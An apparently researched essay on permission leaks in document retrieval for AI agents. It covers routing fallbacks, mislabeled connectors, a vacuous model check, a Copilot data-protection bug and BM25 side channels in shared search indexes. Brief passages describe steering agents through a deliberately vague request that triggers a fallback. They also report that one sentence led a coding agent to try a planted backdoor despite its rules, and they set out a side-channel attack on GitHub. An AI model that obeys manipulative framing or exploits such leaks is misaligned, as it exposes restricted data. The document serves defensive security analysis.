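A router can handle an ambiguous request by running a broad search instead of choosing a domain. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe LinkedIn's job search in *A Unified Structured Query Understanding Framework for Industrial Semantic Search*. A small language model sorts each query into one of four routes, and unsupported or unclear queries go to a keyword-only search designed for high recall, which means finding as many relevant results as possible even if irrelevant ones are included. The team calls this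 fallback conservative because it avoids imposing filters the user may not have wanted. When LinkedIn introduced a similar router for people search in the United States, 3.7% of about 1.56 million queries went to the fallback.

Searching all job advertisements is harmless because employers write them for strangers to find. Searching all of a company's files is riskier. It also fails open, and the permission check must then screen every matching HR and finance file, so any mislabeled file can reach the agent. Routing the request to the clients domain would normally have excluded those files from the search.

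Where labels are reliable, a broad search may still be the better fallback. Mouzouni compared the routed pipeline with a plain filter that searched all eight files and dropped those the sales role may not read. Of the 200 queries, 134 had a relevant file that sales may read. The routed pipeline returned such a file for 105 of them, with an average of 2.8 files per query. The filter did so for 131, with an average of 5.4 files per query, and for 116 when limited to its top three files. Routing returned nothing for 44 queries, compared with 2 for the filter. The queries were not selected for ambiguity, and the router used keywords.

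An empty answer fails closed, since the system delivers nothing. The agent cannot tell whether the firm has no file on Henderson or the router failed to interpret the request, and it may report that no file exists. An empty answer can also reveal something about restricted files, depending on why it is empty. A refusal with a stated reason also fails closed, but the agent then knows to rephrase. Either way, the agent goes without documents it was entitled to read. LinkedIn counts a request as failed when its model wrongly classifies a valid query as unsupported and blocks the search. Its new system reduced request failures by 17%, which Liu, Yao and colleagues attribute mainly to better routing and tagging.

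A system can also fail closed and still answer. *ComplianceGate* (Dey, 2026) routes queries for banks and other regulated firms, which must keep queries containing personal data on local servers. When the classifier's confidence is below 80%, the router treats the query as if it contained personal data and keeps it local. The equivalent for documents would be to search only the sources that every employee may read. The sales agent might then find nothing useful about Henderson, but a wrong label on an HR file would do no harm, because the search would never reach that file.

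### Asking which Henderson

The remaining fallback is to ask the user. When a query is too ambiguous to act on, chATLAS asks for clarification or briefly explains what it covers. Liu, Yao and colleagues also conclude that some short queries cannot be resolved without asking, though they do not address how to design such questions. Asking fails closed, because the system does not act on the request until the user answers, and a good answer gives better results than any guess.

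A clarifying question can itself leak restricted information. If the router asks a sales team, "Do you mean Henderson the client, or the Henderson in the disciplinary file?", the team learns that the file exists even though it receives no document. The router should therefore build the options it offers only from material the requester may read.

Even a clarifying question with harmless options can break noninterference if restricted sources influence the scores. If HR adds a restricted source that mentions Henderson, the score for clients might drop from 0.7 to 0.48, and the sales agent then gets a question instead of the client profile. Computing the scores only from material the agent is permitted to see prevents this and often makes the question unnecessary.

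Asking also takes up users' attention, and people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) measured this trade-off for actions that agents propose, such as deleting a file. For each action, a model had to choose between executing it, asking the user and refusing. Open models with three to four billion parameters executed more than 56% of the actions they should have asked about. DeepSeek-V3 asked about only 3.7% of the actions it should have executed, but it executed more than 57% of those it should have asked about. The strongest commercial models in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made the right choice about 70% to 73% of the time.

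Chen and colleagues trained a guard model of their own with an adjustable threshold. If "refuse" is the most probable choice, the guard refuses. Otherwise it compares only the probabilities of executing and asking:

execute if p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask)) ≥ τ, and ask if not

Raising τ makes the system ask more questions, but no value of τ makes it execute a request it would otherwise refuse. A document router could work the same way, with a threshold that determines whether it searches or asks but doesn't affect the permission check.

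These results also matter because a router that serves agents sends its question to a language model, which may decide which Henderson is meant without asking the person it works for.

The table assumes that a fixed check covers every unit the search returns.

| Fallback | Relevance | Access | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | A second guess, often wrong when the wording is vague | Safe if the labels are correct | Open |
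| Search of everything | Finds most permitted documents, along with irrelevant ones | Safe if the labels are correct, but exposes every wrong label | Open |
| Search of sources open to all staff | Misses documents meant for particular roles | Safe even if labels on restricted files are wrong | Closed for restricted sources |
| Question to the user | Best, if someone who knows the answer replies | Delivers nothing, but the options can reveal restricted files | Closed until answered |
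| Empty answer | None, and the agent may conclude that no file exists | Delivers nothing | Closed |
| Refusal with a reason | None until the agent rephrases | Delivers nothing | Closed |

### Why the fallback gets the hardest requests

A threshold keeps the requests that are easy for the model and sends the harder ones to the fallback, so a method's average accuracy across all requests can badly overstate how well it will do as a fallback.

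Suppose a router receives 200 requests. Its model is confident about 160 of them and gets 136 of those right. Keyword rules handle the other 40. At 63%, their average accuracy in Mouzouni's tests, the rules would get about 25 right, for a total of 161, or 81%. If they get only 14 right, the total is 150, or 75%. Only the 63% comes from Mouzouni's tests; the rest of the example is invented.

The rules can still average 63%. They would get 112 of the 160 easy requests right (70%) and 14 of the 40 hard ones (35%), for a total of 126 out of 200. A request that mentions an unpaid invoice is easy for both methods, and a request for "the Henderson context" is hard for both.

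In general, if the model keeps a share c of the requests, the router's accuracy is

c × (model's accuracy on the requests it keeps) + (1 − c) × (fallback's accuracy on the rest)

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.75. To judge whether the fallback is worth having, a developer needs to know how many of the 40 requests the model would have got right. Switching to the rules loses four correct answers if that number is 18 and gains four if it is 10.

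Few studies have directly measured what happens to ambiguous requests. The figures in *Act2Intention* imply that about 18% of the guesses below the 0.60 threshold would have succeeded, compared with 29% of those above it. The threshold set aside harder cases, but *Act2Intention* withheld them without trying a second method on them.

Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied a smartwatch voice assistant for older and chronically ill people. The confidence of the assistant's classifier fell below the threshold on 6% to 7% of requests. Over six months, the researchers collected 3,030 distinct low-confidence utterances. About 71% were unintended, such as background conversation or television. Of the 892 meant for the assistant, 731 were clear requests for something it could do, and only 58 were ambiguous.

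Low confidence was therefore a poor sign of ambiguity. If the assistant had asked "What do you mean?" every time, it would mostly have been questioning people who had been clear or responding to background sound, such as a television. Typed requests to a document router contain no background noise or transcription errors, so the mix of causes would differ. Schneider and colleagues collected only inputs below the confidence threshold, so their data cannot show how many ambiguous requests the classifier accepted with high confidence.

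A small classifier trained on these utterances sorted them by what the user wanted with 84% accuracy, compared with 75% and 76% for two language models of about four billion parameters. These results suggest that a fallback trained on the requests the main model rejects may do much better than general keyword rules.

Another option is to run the weaker method first. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) uses small classifiers for the easy cases and passes the uncertain ones to a large language model. To shorten the prompt, one version lists only the intents the classifiers rank as most likely. In validation, that list included the right intent just over 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, the large model could not choose the right intent.

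### What a confidence score can miss

For a threshold of 0.8 to keep requests that the router gets right at least 80% of the time, the score must be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. In *Act2Intention*, only 44% of the guesses that scored above 0.80 matched what the user wanted.

A badly calibrated score can still be useful if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones, but some scores fail even at that. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that decides appeals. In a test on 139 cases, the system rated its confidence as high in 70% of the cases it got right and 64% of those it got wrong. Keeping only the high-confidence cases would have raised accuracy from 74% to 76%. Similarly, *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (2026) compared four language models, whose stated confidence stayed high whether or not they had found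 the right term.

Developers can instead run the model several times on one request and measure how often its answers agree. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, did this with a model that turns an engineer's instructions into commands for a network switch. If answer c makes up a share p(c) of K samples, the uncertainty is

U = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log K

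and the confidence is 1 − U. For example, if a router's model reads the Henderson request five times and picks clients four times and HR once, U is 0.31 and the confidence is 0.69. If it picks clients all five times, the confidence is 1, even if the person wanted the invoice.

In the experiment, setting aside the least consistent answers first worked better than setting answers aside at random. But the scores were far off as probabilities, with confidence and accuracy differing by 0.56 to 0.59 on average in three of the four set-ups. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference command, which may exaggerate the gap. They conclude that the score can be used to choose which outputs a person should review first but does not yet support a fixed cut-off, partly because checking for agreement does not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

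The model's uncertainty about individual words tended to be higher on values such as names and numbers when the instruction was missing a value, and higher on command words when the task description was vague. A router could use this to choose between asking "Which Henderson?" and asking for the whole request again.

Developers usually set thresholds by hand, and a value that works in one system means little in another. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), a question-answering system on Islamic topics, uses 0.5. Below that, it replaces its language model with a classifier that compares the request with stored examples of each intent. This second classifier calculates its own confidence from the two best similarity scores:

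confidence = (best − second best) / 2 + 0.5

A tie between two intents gives a score of exactly 0.5, and every other result is higher. If the developers also applied their threshold of 0.5 to the second classifier, it would never reject an answer, even when both intents fit the request equally well.

An attacker can also word a request to trigger the fallback. Vague phrasing lowers the model's score, and the keyword rules then route the request based on a single keyword the attacker chose. For example, "The Henderson thing, payroll or whatever" could be sent to HR. This helps the attacker only if the route itself grants access.

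Other wordings can fail to trigger a protective fallback. Dey's classifier reads only the first 128 tokens of a query, but the router forwards the whole query. An account number after those tokens cannot lower the score, so the query could leave the country with high confidence. Dey acknowledges that a query misclassified as free of personal data could break the data rule, and suggests a higher threshold for firms that cannot tolerate any violation, but this would catch only mistakes that the classifier is unsure about.

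### When the router is down

A router also needs a fallback for when its model is unavailable. The chATLAS router fails open, so if the call to the model returns an error, the query goes on to the normal search.

Failing open there does not give outsiders access to documents, because CERN's single sign-on identifies users and the application verifies that they belong to ATLAS before they can search. The router then blocks dangerous requests, rejects questions unrelated to ATLAS, and refers questions about who holds a post to the official appointments database. An error therefore disables the router's screening but not the membership check. Egan and colleagues chose this behaviour to keep the service available. In a company with separate HR and finance files, failing open would be equally safe for access only if a fixed check still covered every unit after the search.

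Fanar-Sadiq switches to the same second classifier when the model's confidence is low, when its output is malformed and when the call fails. That classifier receives the hard requests when confidence is low, but every request during an outage. In the invented example, an outage would put all 200 requests through the keyword rules, and the router's accuracy would fall from 75% to 63%.

An outage can also change what the same request returns. Suppose the sales agent asks what the firm agreed with Henderson about payment. The model routes the request to clients, and the agent receives the notes. The next day the model is down, the keyword rules match "payment" to finance, and the check discards everything the search finds. Delivery safety holds on both days, and nobody has changed a document, a role or a label, but the agent may now report that there is no agreement.

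Someone investigating the difference needs to know which method chose the route. The chATLAS log helps because it records the chosen intent, model, prompt version and confidence score for each decision. A router that caches classifications should leave out those made during an outage, or it will keep using the weaker method's choices after the model is available again.

### Binding the fallback to a policy

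In most of these systems, the developer alone decides where a fallback may send a request. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, also give the client a say. They study gateways, which pass an application's requests to one of several model providers and can switch providers when one fails. A gateway's operator could use such a switch to substitute a cheaper model without telling the client.

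Under their design, the operator and the client each write a policy. It lists the permitted routes, the routes where a request may start, the permitted switches and the maximum number of attempts. A switch has three parts (u, ω, v), meaning that the gateway may move from route u to route v after failure ω. The gateway may use only the switches that appear in both policies:

T = T(operator) ∩ T(client)

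The gateway also takes the lower of the two policies' limits on attempts. If both policies let requests start at provider A and allow a switch to provider B after a timeout, B may answer only after A times out, not first or after a different kind of failure. If the policies share no switch, fallback is off, but the permitted starting routes still work. The gateway cannot switch once it has begun sending a response. Afterwards, it signs a record of the route, which the client can check against the policies.

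The contract covers model providers, but a document router could use the same form. The sales team's policy might allow a switch from the client files to the sales files when a search finds nothing. HR's policy might let HR staff start in the HR files and forbid switches into them from anywhere else. A fallback could then never send a sales request to the HR files, however unclear the reference to Henderson was. The policies could also list separate conditions, so that the router asks a question when confidence is low and refuses the request during an outage.

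Wang and Tian ran 30 live requests through a prototype on Amazon's cloud, but each request had only one route, so the trial did not test fallback. A policy on switching routes also has no effect on a confident mistake. If the model gives HR a score of 0.95 for a sales request, no fallback occurs, and only a restriction on starting routes or the permission check can keep the employee's file from the sales agent.

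## How restricted documents arrive although every permission check passes

The permission check can keep an employee's file from the sales agent only if the file is labeled correctly. In the April evaluation of Context Kubernetes, the connectors had mislabeled the HR and finance files.

### One missing setting

Mouzouni sent the sales agent's 47 queries through two pipelines. One had no access control and returned up to twenty keyword matches from the whole repository. The other ran the full sequence of routing, connectors, permission check and ranking. Mouzouni counted a delivered unit as a leak if it came from HR or finance.

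A connector has a path scope, a setting that limits it to one folder. In April, every connector in this experiment lacked one, so each served the whole repository and put its own role labels on whatever it fetched. A request then went like this:

1. The agent asks about the sales pipeline, and the router picks sales.
2. The sales connector searches all eight files and finds, among others, the HR policy.
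3. The connector labels the HR policy as readable by sales, because it gives that label to everything.
4. The permission check finds the sales role on the label and lets the file through.

Restricted files reached the agent in 38 of the 47 queries. Of the 76 leaked units, 37 came from HR policy and 39 from finance budgets. The pipeline returned nothing for eight queries, so only one of the 39 non-empty responses was free of restricted material. Leakage was not much worse without access control, with 87 units leaked in 46 queries.

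A file's label depended on which connector fetched it. A sound check tests whether r ∈ π(u), where the label π(u) belongs to the file. In the April configuration, π(u) was simply the list of roles of whichever connector the router had chosen, so the condition amounted to

r ∈ roles(f(q))

File u no longer appears in it. The route itself granted access, even though a fixed check ran after the search and covered every unit.

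Better routing would not have solved this. Even when the router correctly sent a sales question to sales, the search could return the HR policy, although an HR question correctly sent to HR returned nothing. Such matches were common because the search matched any file whose text or path contained any word of the query, even "the". A more selective search would probably have leaked less often than 38 times in 47, but any restricted file it found through the sales connector would still have passed the check.

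The connector also failed open, serving everything when its path was not set. If it had served nothing, someone would have noticed the empty responses.

### Why seven clean tests missed it

The permission engine, which runs the check, had passed all seven of its tests. They included permitted reads, refusals across domains, a switch that ends a session immediately, and attempts to break the engine's rules.

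These tests supplied units with labels already attached. Write π*(u) for the roles that the owner of a document wants to let in, and π(u) for the roles on its label. A leak occurs when

r ∈ π(u) but r ∉ π*(u)

A test of the engine supplies π(u) and checks the decision, so it can reveal a mistake in the comparison but not a difference between π and π*. More tests of this kind would not have helped, because the connector created the difference before the engine received the unit, and none of the seven cases used a connector.

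To find the leak, a tester has to send a request through the whole pipeline and compare the delivered files with a separate record of who may read them. Mouzouni's experiment used the files' domains as that record. If it had relied on the labels the connector attached, it would have reported no leaks.

### What the corrected connectors delivered

For the correction, Mouzouni limited each connector to its own folder. A further version also gave the sales domain the client profiles as a second source. Of the 47 queries, 35 have a relevant file that a sales agent may read, and these are the "answerable" queries in the table.

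| 47 queries | No access control | Connectors without a path | Connectors with a path | With a path, plus client files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of units the agent received | 7.1 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Queries that returned nothing | 0 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Queries that leaked | 46 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| HR and finance units delivered | 87 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Answerable queries reached, of 35 | 34 | 32 | 21 | 28 |
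| Share of delivered units that were relevant | 18.5% | 18.5% | 58.3% | 25.9% |

The zeros follow from Mouzouni's experimental setup. Once each connector labels files by folder, the permission check and the definition of a leak use the same table of domains and roles, so the check drops any unit that would count as a leak. The result confirms that the connectors now have the right settings, but it is not evidence that routing prevents leaks, and more queries would not change that.

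The measured number of answerable queries reached fell from 32 to 21. The faulty connectors had hidden the router's mistakes. When the router sent a question about a client to sales, the sales connector still found the client's profile because it searched everything. With the correct path, the connector found nothing useful for that question.

Adding the client files recovered seven of the eleven lost queries but brought in a lot of irrelevant material. The agent received 147 units instead of 36, and only 38 of them were relevant, up from 21.

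### A plain filter does about as well

If the permission check prevents the leaks, the router must find better material to be worth using. Mouzouni tested this on 200 queries by comparing the router with a plain filter, which searches everything and drops forbidden files. The filter leaks nothing, again by construction. It returns more files than the router, which tends to lower its precision score, so Mouzouni also cut its ranked list to the top few results.

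| 200 queries | Filter, all results | Filter, top 3 | Filter, top 2 | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units delivered per query | 5.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Empty responses | 2 | 2 | 2 | 44 |
| Answerable queries reached, of 134 | 131 | 116 | 102 | 105 |
| Pooled precision | 16.5% | 23.9% | 28.7% | 23.7% |
| Per-query precision | 16.4% | 23.7% | 28.5% | 36.6% |

The fairest comparison is between the router and the top-three filter, because they deliver about the same amount of text. The filter reached 11 more answerable queries. Even the top-two filter reached 102 answerable queries while delivering over a quarter less text than the router.

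The router and the top-three filter have equal pooled precision, which is the number of relevant units delivered divided by the total number delivered. The router has much higher per-query precision, which is the relevant share of each non-empty response, averaged over those responses. This average leaves out the 44 queries for which the router returned nothing.

Leaving empty responses out of average per-query precision can give a high score to a system that rarely answers. Suppose one system gets four questions and returns the right file for one and nothing for the other three. Its precision is 100%. Another system returns the right file and a wrong one for each of the same four questions. Its precision is 50%, although it found four right files and the first system found only one.

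If empty responses counted as zero, the router's per-query precision would fall from 36.6% to 28.5%, and the top-three filter's from 23.7% to 23.5%. The router would still score higher, partly because a per-query average weights every response equally, whether it contains one file or five.

Scoring every empty response as zero is also too harsh. For 66 of the 200 queries, the sales agent may not read any relevant file, so the best response is an empty one. The router failed on 29 answerable queries, so at least 15 of its 44 empty responses were to queries it could not have answered. The filter returned irrelevant files for nearly all of those 66. An operator who pays for every token, or whose agent easily makes mistakes when given irrelevant text, might reasonably prefer the router's empty responses. But up to 29 of them withheld relevant files that the agent was allowed to read.

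Mouzouni concludes that routing adds little to a ranked access filter on this collection. The evidence is thin. One person designed the experiments, wrote the system and judged the results. The eight files are synthetic, and most of the 200 queries are template paraphrases. Many files tie in the filter's ranking, so its score depends on how the software breaks ties. Across 200 random tie-breaking orders, the top-three filter reached between 115 and 125 answerable queries, always more than the router. On the original 47 queries, the filter reached 29 of 35 and the router 28, a difference well within the noise. Filtering is also easier with only eight files to search. With a million files, a router that picks the right department might help far more, and a router more accurate than keyword rules might do so even on a small collection.

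These limits matter less for the finding that files can leak, because one example is enough to show that a pipeline can deliver restricted files while every permission check passes. Anyone can reproduce the leak by running the published code.

### What the April versions had claimed

Three versions of the paper appeared on 13, 14 and 16 April 2026, all with the faulty connectors. The revision lists the connectors' faults.

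| April claim | Correction |
|---|---|
| Versions 1 and 2 presented a leak rate of 21.6% as an improvement | The pipeline leaked in most queries because the connectors had no path |
| Versions 1 and 2 reported 14 percentage points less noise, meaning irrelevant material | The reduction came from empty responses |
| Version 3 attributed 307 leaks on the 200 queries largely to a rule for sharing between domains | The missing path caused them |
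| Version 3 stated that model checking had verified the safety properties | The safety conditions could not fail |
| A governed pipeline handled outdated content better | The "governed" side was a filter written by hand for the test |
| Role-based control cannot tell an email with prices from one without | The prototype does not distinguish them either, and restricts all email |

The claim about noise can be reconstructed from the corrected figures. On average, 81.4% of each non-empty response was irrelevant, both with and without access control. The governed pipeline returned nothing for eight of the 47 queries, and counting those responses as free of noise lowers its average to 81.4% × 39/47 = 67.5%, a drop of 14 points. The drop comes entirely from how the empty responses were counted, since the pipeline was no better at choosing files.

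Context Kubernetes does let some domains share material through a broker, but this sharing rule can explain only about a dozen of the 307 leaks. A second pipeline with the same router and connectors, but without the rule, leaked 295 units.

The claim about model checking is the most instructive of these errors, because a formal check normally provides stronger evidence than tests. A model checker takes a precise description of a system and searches every state the system can reach for one that violates a stated condition. Mouzouni wrote the description in the specification language TLA+, and version 3 reported that the safety properties held in all 4.6 million states.

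The conditions relied on two flags that were supposed to record a safety violation. No step in the description ever set either flag, so the conditions held in every state. They would have held even if the description had the system send the payroll to everyone, as long as no step set a flag. The run did verify that every variable always held a value of the right type, which helps catch mistakes in the description but doesn't check access.

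Mouzouni has since written a description that records the true age of the content the system delivers, giving the first version of the safety condition that could fail. The standard checker has not yet run on this description, but a simpler search program and a calculation by hand both found a violation. The system stores each source's freshness and updates it periodically. After seven ticks of the model's clock, the stored value is out of date and the system delivers content that expired one tick earlier.

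### Freshness that never reached the documents

The working prototype has a more basic freshness problem than a one-tick delay. Its design goals forbid delivering expired units and require a warning on stale ones, which are old but not yet expired. A background process called the reconciliation loop monitors the sources and marks each as fresh, stale or expired.

The loop passed all nine of its tests. It detected a stale source in 0.65 milliseconds and a disconnected one in 0.02, and it took 23 milliseconds on average to go through 20 sources. But the prototype never copies these states to the units it delivers, so they all keep the default status "fresh". As with the permission engine, the tests covered the component, which worked, but not its faulty connection to the documents.

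Connecting the two would still leave some outdated content in place. Mouzouni built a small repository with an old price list, the profile of a former client marked "do not contact", and two reports on the same project, an earlier one in which it was "on track" and a later one in which it was "at risk". A question about the project's status returned both reports, and the agent had no way to tell which was current. The source was up to date by the loop's measure, because it contained exactly the files it was supposed to contain.

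Of the other three queries in this experiment, two returned the former client's profile, which is arguably correct because the agent can read the warning in it. The third, about prices, returned nothing, so it did not test whether the agent would receive the old list. Four queries are too few to show how often such failures happen, but the prototype has no mechanism for detecting contradictory or superseded documents.

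### When the user may read a file but the agent may not

Context Kubernetes gives an agent a narrower profile than its user because the agent often needs less access. A sales representative might be allowed to read every contract, while the agent that drafts their emails needs only the price list. This limits the damage if someone manipulates the agent. In an earlier study of coding agents, Mouzouni found that one sentence describing the task as a search for hidden things led one model to try to use a planted backdoor in over a third of trials, despite an instruction to respect all rules.

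When an administrator registers an agent, the prototype checks that the agent's profile is narrower than its role's permissions, but it does not apply the profile when the agent reads. In the corrected experiment with client files, 10 of the 147 delivered units were outside the agent's profile. The leak count was still zero because only files that the sales role may not read counted as leaks, and the role could read all ten.

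Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents, had a similar fault in early 2026. A company can set a data loss prevention policy that excludes anything labelled "Confidential" from Copilot, even when the person asking is allowed to open it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), drawing on Microsoft's service advisory, reports that Copilot Chat was using labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the policy. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, the advisory of 3 February attributed it to a "code issue", and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

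Microsoft confirmed the fault in a statement to ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*), saying that it "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". That is a fair description, since the emails were the users' own and delivery safety for people held throughout. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact". This is harder to accept because, although the policies still existed, Copilot did not apply them to two folders.

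As Office365ITPros point out, confidential emails obviously end up in Sent Items, so a test on that folder should have been easy to think of. A test that checked only whether the policy engine recognised the label "Confidential" would have passed, as Mouzouni's seven tests did.

Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file can carry the label "Highly Confidential" while no rule for Copilot refers to that label. Copilot's behaviour depends on the rules and on the usage rights that the label grants, even though the label's name suggests protection to anyone who opens the file.

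### Wrong labels in deployed products

Mouzouni's leak arose because a setting on the connector determined who could read a file. Commercial products have such settings too. Microsoft sells connectors that copy material from other companies' systems, such as Salesforce and Confluence, into the index that Copilot searches. An administrator can let a connector follow the source system's permissions or make its content "Visible to everyone" in the organisation. Microsoft warns that choosing the second option by mistake can expose sensitive content. To change the setting later, administrators have to delete the connection and create it again.

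Administrators can at least see this setting on the connection's page, whereas no screen showed the missing path in Context Kubernetes. Microsoft's documentation shows that the mistake is possible but not how often administrators make it.

Companies can also build their own connectors. Microsoft's *Ensure secure access with access control list* explains that the developer's code has to retrieve each item's permissions from the external system, build a list of permitted readers, and send it with the content. A bug in that code would produce wrong lists, which Copilot would then apply.

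A label that was right when the connector created it can also become wrong later. A full crawl updates every item from the source, while an incremental crawl processes only the items that have changed since the last crawl. According to a Microsoft FAQ, incremental crawls do not process permission changes, and they leave deleted items in the index. The FAQ refers to late 2024 as the future, so Microsoft may have changed this since.

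Suppose HR finds a disciplinary file in a shared folder on Monday and restricts it. If the system runs only incremental crawls until Sunday, the index keeps the old label, so each permission check passes and the sales agent can find the file all week. Even if HR had deleted the file, the agent could still have found the copy in the index.

These gaps vary widely in length. Budigi and Sirigiri studied a system that keeps documents' metadata and vectors in separate databases, and found an average delay of 3.54 milliseconds between an update to a document's metadata and the matching update to its vector. That delay concerns outdated content, not permissions, but it shows how short the gap can be when software passes on each change as it happens instead of waiting for the next crawl.

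Even a low rate of wrong labels can cause frequent leaks, because one search may match many restricted files. If 5% of restricted files wrongly list the sales role, independently of one another, and a search matches 20 restricted files, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the check. Liu and colleagues report that some defences based on graphs of linked documents remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are randomly corrupted. Real errors are often more clustered. A wrong connector setting mislabels every file in a source at once, which causes more damage but is easier to find, since checking a few files would reveal it.

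### Correct labels on files that too many people may read

In all these cases, the label differs from the permissions in the source system. Copying the permissions accurately would fix that, but it would not fix oversharing, where the source system itself gives too many people access. Microsoft has observed that some people prefer to share files with large groups instead of individuals. Copilot uses everything a person has access to, including files they did not know they could open, so it can appear to expose material they could already open.

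*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. The sketch is fiction, but Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. His statement is weak evidence of how common these cases are, because he named none of them and Zenity sells software that monitors agents. Microsoft, which has less reason to exaggerate, also describes oversharing as one of the most common risks for companies that introduce Copilot.

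According to Bargury, companies relied on the effort of searching as an unofficial form of protection. An employee could have found the restructuring file by opening one shared folder after another, but hardly anyone would have spent the hours. An agent searches all the folders in seconds.

Documents that nobody considered sensitive can also contain sensitive details. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval-augmented generation, notes that people often put personal or confidential information into files without realising that the files will later be indexed for search. For example, a project plan that mentions a colleague's medical leave may be accessible to exactly the group its author chose, but the author was thinking of the people who would open the plan, not everyone in the group whose agent might search for the colleague's name.

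## How the order and scores of permitted results reveal restricted ones

A permission check with correct labels keeps HR files away from the sales agent. But under post-filtering, the search engine ranks those files before the software removes them, so they can still affect the scores and order of the files the agent receives.

### How keyword search scores a document

Keyword search engines rank documents by counting words. A document scores higher the more often it contains the query's words (term frequency), and a word counts for more if fewer documents in the index contain it (document frequency). At a firm with hundreds of contracts, "Henderson" counts for far more than "contract" in the query "Henderson contract".

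The best-known scoring formula is BM25. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, give the version that Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, applies to a document d and a query q:

score(d, q) = Σ idf(t) × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length of d / average length))

idf(t) = ln(1 + (N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5))

The sum runs over the words t of the query. For each word, tf is its term frequency in d, df is its document frequency, and N is the number of documents in the index. The word's weight is its inverse document frequency, idf, which falls as more documents contain the word. The fraction after idf lies between 0 and 1. It grows by less with each repetition of the word and is smaller for long documents. With the usual constants, k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, the fraction for a document of average length is 0.45 if the word appears once and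 0.71 if it appears three times.

N, df and the average length describe the whole index, and engines usually keep one set of these figures because recounting for each user would take longer. If several departments share an index, the figures include documents that the person searching is not allowed to read.

Suppose a shared index holds 1,000 documents, and the only one containing "severance" that sales may read is a client's email. The email is of average length and uses the word once. The agent searches for "severance" and gets the email with its score:

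| Documents in the index that contain "severance" | idf | Score of the email |
|---|---|---|
| The email alone | 6.50 | 2.96 |
| The email and one HR file | 5.99 | 2.72 |
| The email and two HR files | 5.66 | 2.57 |

Only the HR files differ between the rows, so the response breaks noninterference.

Other changes to the index are easy to tell apart from this one. If HR adds a file that does not contain the word, N rises to 1,001 and the idf goes up by 0.001. If HR writes the word into an existing file, the idf goes down by 0.51.

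The score shows that some hidden document contains the word, but not which document or who wrote it. This information is useless if the word is common. But if the word is a project's code name or the name of a company the firm might buy, its presence in the index may itself be what the firm needs to keep secret.

### The first warning

Büttcher and Clarke (2005) were the first to describe this leak, in *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*, which studied search tools for shared computers. Apple's Spotlight kept one index for all users and removed forbidden files from the results after the search. Büttcher and Clarke objected that a search result is inconsistent with a user's view of the files if any aspect of it, such as the order, depends on files the user cannot read. This criterion is close to noninterference.

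They showed that a user who sees BM25 scores and can create files can solve the formula for its unknowns. The user first works out N and the average length, then the exact number of files on the computer that contain a chosen word. They did not demonstrate this on Spotlight because they did not know its ranking formula and could only conjecture that it used similar counts.

Büttcher and Clarke argued that even a count of matching files can do harm. They imagined an industrial spy in a company developing a new chemical process. By checking each week how many files mention each candidate compound, the spy could learn which chemicals the process uses without opening a file. Two users could also pass messages through the counts, and a log of who opened which file would not record them.

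### The leak on live services

The leak remained theoretical until 2017, when Wang, Grubbs and colleagues demonstrated it on commercial services in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*. A large service is harder to attack than a shared computer because it keeps its scoring formula secret and its users constantly add files, which changes N. It also splits its index into parts called shards, each with its own counts, and does not tell users which shard holds their files.

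Wang and colleagues worked without the secret formula, relying only on the fact that a term's score falls as more documents contain it. They compared the score for a word of interest with the score for a random string that nobody else would have written. On GitHub, a score fell from 9.04 to 8.84 when a second document contained the same term. When they repeated an identical search for a minute, the score varied by only about 0.0003, with occasional larger jumps.

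GitHub kept public and private projects in the same indexes, so a free account was enough to learn about private files. The team needed 104 hours to find 191 shards and place a document of its own on each. It then planted 50 random terms in a document belonging to a second account and tested for those terms and 50 that it had not planted. In 50 repetitions, the method found every planted term and never reported any of the others. It could also estimate how many hidden documents contained a term, with an average error of about 0.4% for counts up to 999. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and searched for random strings to avoid learning anything meaningful about other users.

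The method fails for short strings because somebody on a large service has almost always used them already. On GitHub, nearly every string of four or five characters gave a false alarm. The false-alarm rate fell below 0.5% at nine characters and to zero at eleven. The leak is therefore most useful for passwords, account numbers and unusual names, provided the attacker can list the candidates.

Wang and colleagues estimate that an attacker who knows a card number's bank prefix and last four digits could find the rest in under a day. But those known digits leave about a million candidates, and one account could test about 120,000 a day on one shard. The search would take more than eight days unless the attacker could first rule out most of the candidates.

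The same test worked without errors on Orchestrate.io, a hosted database. Slow updates limited the trials on Xen.do, which searched people's email and cloud storage together, but the leak was present there too. Local installations of Elasticsearch and MySQL also had the leak. PostgreSQL and four other systems apparently did not. The researchers think this is mainly because those systems keep a separate index for each customer.

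### Why hiding the scores is not enough

Xen.do responded by removing the scores from its results. The order of the results can still reveal hidden files when a query has several words.

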